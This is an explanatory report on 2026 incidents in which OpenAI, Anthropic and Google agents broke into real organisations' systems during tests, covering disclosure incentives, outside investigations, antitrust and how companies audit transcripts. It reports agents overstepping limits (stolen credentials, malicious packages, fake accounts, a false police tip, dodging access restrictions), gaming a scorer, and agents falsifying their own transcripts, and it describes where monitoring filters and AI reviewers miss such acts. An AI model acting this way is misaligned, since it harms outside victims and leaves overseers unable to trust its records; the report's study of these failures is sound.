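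External discoverers do not have this conflict of interest, although a company that has suffered a break-in may have its own reasons to play down its weaknesses. External discoverers also see mainly what reached their systems. Epoch AI could measure the agents' activity on its website in detail. After noticing the agents, it set up a channel through which they could message its staff, and within three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. But Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model the agents used. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents, identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and said the agents persisted because it had given them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop.

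Neither kind of report is good evidence of how often failures happen. Suppose a developer's agents cause 20 incidents a year, and the company examines 10% of its records and recognises half of the incidents in them. It will find about one (20 × 0.1 × 0.5). If it examines 80% of the records with the same methods, it will find about eight, although its agents behave no worse. The Medicare breach was an old event that became known because a company had started to search. So was the fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed in September, which had happened in January.

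Sorting incidents by when they happened instead of when a company announced them helps, but it does not remove the problem, because companies may search recent records more thoroughly than old ones. Some of the increase could also be real. The events at Epoch AI took place in October, so a search of old records cannot explain them.

Searches that find nothing are also informative, but companies have less reason to announce them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, mentioned at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Readers can conclude little from this result without knowing the number of runs and the method, but if only organisations that find something publish, readers cannot tell a clean record from one that nobody has checked.

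### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

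The investigation added much to public knowledge. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved. People may have confused agents with models, since OpenAI had named two models in July and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

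The researchers also reported that OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents unsolvable hacking tasks, and that these agents looked for a way to deceive the program that scored them. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have inferred this from Hugging Face's server logs.

#### What OpenAI allowed them to examine

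OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on its last week. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security compromise extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine the later episode in which agents compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told the New York Times, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that this episode probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity.

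OpenAI's report and the researchers' longer one are separate accounts of overlapping events. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their remit. A reader who treats their account as an audit of OpenAI's will trust the company's statements about its response more than the evidence allows.

The three-person team could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they had planned to spend two days but eventually spent six, over three visits. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for data. They could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

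If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public would have had a poorer account, and perhaps a misleading one. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third it added 1,196, with some overlap, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Cotra said that the team did not learn about the agents' complex organisation until its last day.

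METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' written reasoning to thirty snippets. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. Still, any investigator who needs a company's permission to return faces this pressure, and removing the company's right to redact would not eliminate it.

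#### Weaknesses in the evidence itself

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review this, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

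Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". The researchers spot-checked it, found errors, and expect that others remain. Their account of the agents' motives deserves less confidence than their count of messages because it depends more on this analysis.

Agents had also interfered with the records. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, and they saw no sign that an agent had erased a log. But by the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it, so the researchers could not rule out that some agents had altered the records.

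### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three break-ins as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than in how the models had learned to behave. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they had no internet access, and so reasonably mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. The evidence for this was largely the models' written reasoning.

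Casar and other members of the House of Representatives challenged that inference in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 10 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often omits the factors that drive its behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated belief in another way, such as by re-running them under changed conditions, and if not, how transcripts alone could support its classification. They also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action.

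Anthropic replied on 24 August. In his second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs or said which period, models and types of evaluation its search had covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. He added that it had mentioned follow-up experiments but given little information about their results. Casar asked for full answers by 15 September and for the eventual publication of METR's full findings.

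Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun to change its explanation. On 31 August it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. On 9 September it published a long assessment that withdrew part of the July account and disclosed the fourth break-in, which showed that it had been reasonable to ask whether there were only three. Anthropic now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

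The assessment names two recurring problems. Anthropic calls one "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. It calls the other "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, sometimes after editing the information it saw, and observed whether it acted differently. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, those signs should have made it stop. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were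 much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack.

The results for the other two models differed. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but continued the attack because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic's unreleased research model had stopped its attack, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. In the re-runs, that model continued most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

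Anthropic has revised its claim that the models' behaviour was largely a reasonable response to false information, but it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline. These positions are compatible, because a break-in can require both an open connection and a reckless model. Anthropic also found no sign that a model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to conceal evidence.

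The July post was accurate about dates, targets and methods, but its interpretation favoured the company. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly, which limited its analysis. Outsiders have good reason to value that speed, and they can accept the facts in an early disclosure without accepting its explanation. The September account is more credible because Anthropic corrected itself publicly when doing so was not in its interest. Anthropic's planned experiments and the House letter both preceded the correction, and it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

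In tests after the AISI incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree, however, about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. More transcripts of the same kind may not settle this, because a model that suspects a test could behave well for either reason.

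### METR's review at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four break-ins. The terms allow broader access than those at OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

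Unless the eight weeks were extended, they would have ended by about early November, but METR does not appear to have published the investigation by then. On 5 November, it did publish a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a document that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Neither report can replace an examination of the incident transcripts.

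METR's access at Anthropic has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

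A right to redact can still keep important evidence from readers. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. A review of the incidents may need fewer redactions, because rivals might learn less about training methods from an account of a break-in. If Anthropic does redact heavily, readers will have METR's judgement of what happened but few ways to check it.

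## Why a company discloses voluntarily, and why it may not

Anthropic redacted METR's November report to avoid helping other AI developers. After an incident, helping other developers can be a reason to publish, since their tests may contain the same fault. But the company that publishes bears the burden, and much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

### Whom a disclosure is for

A victim needs to know which of its systems an agent entered, when, and which passwords or keys to replace. The company can send all of this in a private message. An evaluation vendor needs to know which machines it set up wrongly so it can check other customers' tests. A government wants to know whether anyone else is in danger and whether anyone broke the law, while the public has to decide how far to trust the company.

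A company can inform only some of these audiences. Google told its victims and the authorities but not the public, so a developer that did not buy tests from Irregular learned nothing from the case.

A rival needs certain details about the incident to decide whether and how to search its own records. It needs the type of environment to choose which runs to examine, and the period to decide how far back to look. It also needs to know which assumption failed, meaning something the testers believed but should have checked, such as that a machine was offline. It then needs signs it can search for, such as an outside address, a newly registered account or a phrase in a model's written reasoning.

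| What a rival needs | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, update of 28 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of environment | Internal hacking test with access only to a server that fetches software packages | No change | Capture-the-flag tests run with a named vendor, Irregular |
| Failed assumption | That the package server offered no way onto the internet | The server ran Artifactory, which had an unknown flaw | That the vendor's machines were offline |
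| Period | None | None | Earliest incident in April |
| Signs to search for | Stolen credentials; a hunt for test answers at Hugging Face | Use of exposed logins, text-sharing sites and screenshot services | Attacks on a real company with the fictional target's name; a new account on a package registry; scans of thousands of outside addresses |

After reading OpenAI's first post, a rival could ask whether its own sealed tests were really sealed, but it could do little more. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had said only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". OpenAI's update of 28 July gave rivals better signs to look for, but it was still brief. Fortune (2026) counted seven bullet points, against 23 printed pages from Hugging Face.

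Anthropic's post was more useful to a rival. It named the vendor and described three scenarios in enough detail for another developer to look for the same behaviour. It left out when the internet connection was first open, the name of the malicious package, and the addresses involved. Anthropic gave the technical indicators to the team that runs the package registry.

The two companies also wrote for different readers. OpenAI said it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand the attack and to show what models could now do. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews.

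Even so, OpenAI's less detailed account was enough for Anthropic to start its own search. Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day. In this case, Anthropic only needed to know which assumption had failed, and the other details would mainly have made the search easier. A rival that waited for the fuller account in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* would have started five weeks later.

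### Reasons to publish

An organisation that has suffered a break-in has a strong claim to hear about it from the company responsible. A private message may be enough, but more people would then know about the break-in and could tell others.

Silence becomes less worthwhile for a company as exposure by somebody else becomes more likely. Suppose disclosing an incident costs the company C, exposure would cost it F, and the probability of exposure is p. Silence has the lower expected cost as long as p × F is less than C. If exposure would cost three times as much as a voluntary report, silence saves money only if the chance of exposure is below one third.

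OpenAI could hardly expect the incident to stay secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic faced less risk of exposure at first, because the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. By 27 July, however, it had contacted Irregular and the affected organisations, and any of them could have gone public. Google faced the same risk but stayed silent.

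Concern for reputation can also encourage disclosure, especially when another company has disclosed first. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed the differences between the two cases, most of them favourable to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that responsible practices also help with hiring. In an essay quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. Neither is writing specifically about incident reports, so this is weak evidence that candour about break-ins attracts staff.

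Finally, a company that publishes early can influence the rules. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects the July disclosures to inform regulators' expectations and proposed legislation. Lawmakers will be inclined to regulate test environments if they accept that an incident was mainly a failure of the test setup, as Anthropic first argued, but may want to regulate how developers train and release models if they think the model was reckless. The firm warns against letting Anthropic's description narrow the lesson to the test setup.

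### Reasons to keep quiet

A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that these details would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Staying silent only partly protects the company, because a court can order it to hand over unpublished transcripts and internal messages. But a potential plaintiff first has to know there is something to sue over. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report against its author, would address this risk directly.

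Admitting to an incident can also bring demands outside court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but he asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

A company may also worry about how investors will react. In a 2003 study of ordinary security breaches, Campbell and colleagues found that announcing some of them significantly reduced the company's market value. In October Anthropic filed the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. News of a break-in is unwelcome at such a time, but leaving a serious risk out of the filing could lead to claims from shareholders later.

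A company may withhold information because disclosing it can hurt people outside the company. Anthropic kept its victims' names private, and OpenAI did not name Artifactory at first, presumably because the software's maker was still working on a fix. Once a fix is available, that reason for withholding the product's name no longer applies. Until OpenAI named Artifactory a week later, a rival that used it to isolate its own agents would not have known from the post that the software was vulnerable. A private warning could have informed the rival without alerting attackers.

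Private warnings can leak, however. In 2003 the security company NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a US centre for reporting security problems, claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. An AI incident report may also be commercially sensitive because it can show what an unreleased model can do and how its developer tests it.

### Two economic models of sharing

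Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to exchange information about computer break-ins. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each protect one set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a fraction θ₁ of what it learns. Its probability of a breach, P₁, falls as it spends more and as it receives more from firm 2, although each additional dollar helps less than the one before. A breach costs firm 1 a fixed amount L₁, so it chooses x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

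P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

In their model, Gordon and colleagues assume that sharing has no direct cost and that neither firm gains customers when the other suffers a breach. They make the second assumption to look for obstacles to sharing other than rivalry.

If an outside body enforces sharing, both firms' total costs fall. Each spends no more than before, because the other's information replaces some of its own effort. Security may improve or get worse. In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of received information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending, and security stays the same. Suppose two identical firms would each spend 12 without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, each needs to spend only 8, because it receives the equivalent of 4 from the other.

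The arrangement falls apart once the firms can choose how much to share. If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 has to go back to spending 12. Half of the benefit still reaches firm 1, which can now cut its own spending from 8 to 6. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and both end up sharing nothing and spending 12. This is the free-rider problem: each firm wants the benefit of the other's work without contributing. Gordon and colleagues prove that no sharing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. (The inequality in their proposition has the wrong sign, but their text makes clear that a firm's costs rise as it shares more.)

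One proposal is for the sharing organisation to charge each member for the others' actual losses, offset by a fixed subsidy, so that each firm has a reason to minimise everyone's costs. The organisation would need to be able to measure those losses. In a 2002 survey cited as evidence that existing incentives were too weak, about 48% of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident.

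The proof relies on shared information replacing the recipient's own effort. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure instead prompted Anthropic to search more. In a footnote, Gordon and colleagues consider information that makes the recipient's spending more productive, but call this unrealistic. In that case the recipient spends more, and by the paper's derivation a firm would lower its costs by sharing, provided the other firm shared something in return. So the model may be too pessimistic about news that gives a rival a reason to search. It may be too optimistic in another respect, because a developer whose agents break into somebody else's systems bears only part of the damage.

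*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. News of a firm's breaches may leak from the organisation through which they share information and drive customers away, some of them to the competitor. But customers have more confidence in a firm that receives security information from its competitor.

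Under these assumptions, the firms share some information but not all of it, and when one shares more, so does the other. Larger firms share more. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing makes a competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor can charge more and has less reason to start a price war.

The optimistic conclusion depends heavily on how customers react. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a small initial amount of sharing helps more by raising customers' confidence than it hurts through leaks. If a competitor's sharing reduced demand instead, neither firm would share anything.

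AI developers do seem to sell close substitutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US competition law, cited near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. How customers react to incidents is less clear. They may trust Google's agents more if Google can learn from OpenAI's mistakes, or a break-in by one company's agents may deter them from using any company's agents. A company that publishes its report is also certain to get bad publicity, whereas in the model it only risks a leak.

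### A payoff example

The table uses invented numbers. Developers A and B have each found an incident in their own tests. A developer that publishes loses 2 through legal risk and embarrassment. The other developer gains 3 because it can repair the same fault before it causes damage.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −2, B: 3 |
| A stays silent | A: 3, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

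If B publishes, A gets 3 by staying silent and only 1 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by also staying silent and loses 2 by publishing. Silence is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both stay silent and get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had published.

Making the information more valuable to the other developer does not give A a reason to publish. Even if each report were worth 10 to the other developer, A would still lose 2 by publishing. Lower legal risk is not enough by itself either. If a safe harbour reduced that loss to 0.5, A would still prefer silence unless publishing also brought it some benefit. With a reputational gain of 1, A would be 0.5 better off publishing, whatever B did.

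The risk of exposure can also change the choice. If a developer that stays silent has a 50% chance of being exposed, and would lose 5 if it were, its expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the original loss from publishing. Both developers then publish. Journalists, victims and vendors who might reveal an incident can therefore influence a company's decision even when they reveal nothing.

Repetition could also encourage disclosure. Suppose each developer publishes until the other keeps an incident quiet, then stops for good. A developer that goes silent gets 3 now and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps publishing gets 1 in every round. Publishing is at least as good if the chance of another round is two thirds or more. But each developer would have to know when the other had kept an incident quiet, and silence might only mean that the other had found none.

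### Whether competition law stands in the way

Companies sometimes cite competition law (called antitrust law in the US) as a reason for not talking to rivals. The Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can contribute to such an agreement, because rivals who know each other's prices, costs or release dates can more easily stop competing.

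In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Accounts differ on what such a waiver would cover. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes joint work on safety standards, while Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes talks about joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown.

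Ferguson objected three days after the essay appeared, stressing that this was his personal opinion. He said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He worries that a few large companies could help write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, while also gaining permission to coordinate with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

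The antitrust objection is much weaker against sharing the facts of an incident. An agreement to slow development limits what companies offer their customers, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Reporting that a vendor's test machines were online doesn't restrict anyone's output. In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers sharing incident reports and model vulnerabilities similar to those exchanges, and considers discussions of capabilities, release dates or the pace of innovation riskier.

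Events support this reading. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A developer that decides on its own to publish an account of an incident has made no agreement with a rival.

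Private exchanges need more care. OpenAI said in its 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A similar remark in a private message would reveal something about release plans to a competitor, and the sender could omit it without making the warning less useful. A joint decision about what to do next would be riskier. Anthropic was free to suspend its own cyber evaluations in July, but if several developers agreed to suspend theirs and delay their models until all had finished their repairs, they would be coordinating the pace of development.

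Some legal uncertainty remains even when a company shares only the facts. The agencies' guidance governs only their own enforcement, and Mondaq notes that private plaintiffs may still sue. A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting.

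## How a company searches its own records for similar failures

A company can search its own records without a rival's cooperation or an antitrust lawyer's advice. A retrospective audit starts with a question and a list of records. Software narrows the list, reviewers read what it flags, and the company checks likely incidents with its vendor or the victims and notifies those affected. The findings may justify a wider search. Anthropic has described its audit in some detail, including the parts that went wrong.

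### Setting the question

In July, Anthropic asked only whether Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment. The question was narrow enough that the company identified three incidents within two days.

A narrow question also misses many possible failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, five days before the review began. The July question missed it because the model's task was to work on live web pages, so it had no sealed environment to leave. Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, according to the police department's account in Search Engine Journal. The question would also have missed an agent that attacked its developer's own servers without reaching the internet.

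OpenAI is looking for activity on external systems that nobody explicitly requested, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. This is broader than Anthropic's July search and covers spam on a hobbyist's wiki as well as a break-in, so OpenAI's review should find more cases even if the two companies' agents behave identically.

### Listing the records

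An audit's coverage is the share of relevant records it examines, and its sensitivity is the probability that it detects an incident in a record it examines. An audit can miss an incident because of a gap in either, and the remedies differ. Better reviewers can raise sensitivity, but they can't find incidents in transcripts that nobody selected for review.

Anthropic's July list contained 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have obtained internet access. That belief was an unreliable way to choose runs, because the incidents had happened on machines that Anthropic had thought were offline.

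In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the July scan had missed. The machines in these runs had also had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it a duplicate network address, which left the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, could not, and looked for another way to finish. It found a machine on the internet that belonged to an unrelated organisation. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings to make access easier.

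None of this was subtle, and Anthropic recognised it once it scanned the transcript. The July search had missed the case because its coverage was poor. Anthropic explains that it relied on an agentic search because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where to look, and it can overlook a whole set of files without anyone noticing.

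A second list from a different source might have exposed the gap. Irregular had built the evaluations behind all four incidents, so an obvious check would have been to compare Anthropic's records with Irregular's records of which tests it had supplied and when. Anthropic instead discovered the omission because it had to prepare its records for an outside investigator. A company that never expects to show its records to anyone has less reason to check whether its list is complete.

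### Filtering and reading

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The search covered everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It also covered records from reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

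The scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have searched the 9.2 million transcripts by reading them. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, and the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package included 1,881 actions. Even at five minutes per transcript, reading them all would take one person about 380 working years.

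The first stage makes sense because an agent cannot attack an outside system without contacting an outside address. But the filter only catches addresses that appear in the transcript, so it may miss a program that connects to a server without displaying the server's address. Network logs would help find these connections. They would also help when agents deliberately conceal their actions, which the outside investigators at OpenAI found in some of its agents' transcripts.

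Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began scanning 481 million transcripts to check for more, although The Next Web writes that finding them required the scan. The same article argues that almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale. But a smaller developer also has fewer transcripts to search, and finding the January case took a better list rather than more computing power.

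The difficulty in the second stage is that real incidents are so rare. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If each run corresponds to one transcript, only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to a known incident. If Claude had wrongly raised an alarm on just 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, Anthropic's staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to read. A company can reduce that number by telling the reviewer to report only clear cases, but then it will miss more real incidents.

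Human reviewers also make mistakes at this stage. In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use too long. The company has been tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

Someone still has to read the transcripts closely, because a filter can detect that an agent reached a real server but not what kind of failure occurred. Anthropic is less worried about the January incident than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop, which a list of the addresses it contacted would not have shown.

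### Confirming what happened

A transcript contains only the agent's side of an intrusion, so the company has to compare it with what others know. By September, for example, Anthropic believed that the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package all belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. That would make the incident less harmful than the number alone suggests, although one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the vendor's live database.

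Anthropic's September assessment still had some details wrong after weeks of analysis, and the company corrected two of them the day after publishing it. The registry had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had got into only one of the several neighbouring systems it tried to enter.

A vendor can confirm how it configured the test machines, and Anthropic carried out its July review with one such vendor, Irregular. Victims can say whether the account the agent logged into was real and what it gave access to, but they may be hard to contact. Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations involved when it published on 30 July.

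The company should start notifying people before it finishes all this checking, because the victim may be about to delete its logs. In the January case, the intrusion was already about seven months old when Anthropic found it.

### Widening the search

In August, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, which covered hacking and other subjects. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, without compromising anything outside. Some of these cases would probably qualify as near misses under the US agencies' definition. An audit that records only break-ins would omit them, and the company would lose the chance to fix the faults before a more capable model finds them.

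Anthropic's report of 9 October covered wider testing and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company listed four types of unintended behaviour, including exploiting software flaws, submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data.

A search for hacking tests that had gone wrong would have missed one incident that began with an ordinary task. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Mythos 5 had to identify the place shown in a photo and tried to consult a local government's property map. It could not click through the web page as a person would, so it found access tokens (strings that work like temporary passwords) and sent its queries straight to the map's server.

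Another case came from an Anthropic researcher's everyday use of Mythos 5. While getting figures from a state agency, the model found that the agency's public dashboard gave every visitor a token, and it used one to query the database without paying the usual fee. An audit of evaluations would have missed this because nobody was evaluating the model at the time.

Anthropic published the result of its scan of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The scan may not have included the transcript of the tip, or may have included it without the tip being recognised. The reviewer may also have recognised the tip and judged it less severe than the four break-ins. It is unclear which happened. The September result, that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity", is compatible with all three possibilities, so it did not show that Claude had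 done nothing else wrong.

### OpenAI's review and what the counts mean

OpenAI's review has taken longer. On 25 September, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company was still trying to establish how much its agents had done, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that day that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It declined to say when the agents had posted them, whether they were AI-generated, or whether they identified real people.

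Axios reported the next day that tens of thousands of cases were under investigation. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Mint reports that OpenAI expects the review to take months.

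These numbers and Anthropic's count different things, so comparing them does not show that one company has behaved much worse or searched much harder.

| Figure | Developer | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | Anthropic | Evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet |
| 481 million | Anthropic | Transcripts in the wide scan, including training records and subagent logs |
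| 9.2 million | Anthropic | Transcripts that the first stage flagged and Claude then reviewed |
| 4 | Anthropic | Break-ins found by September, comprising seven runs |
| 50 petabytes | OpenAI | Stored data under review |
| Tens of thousands | OpenAI | Cases under investigation in late September |
| More than 100 | OpenAI | Organisations it had alerted by early October |
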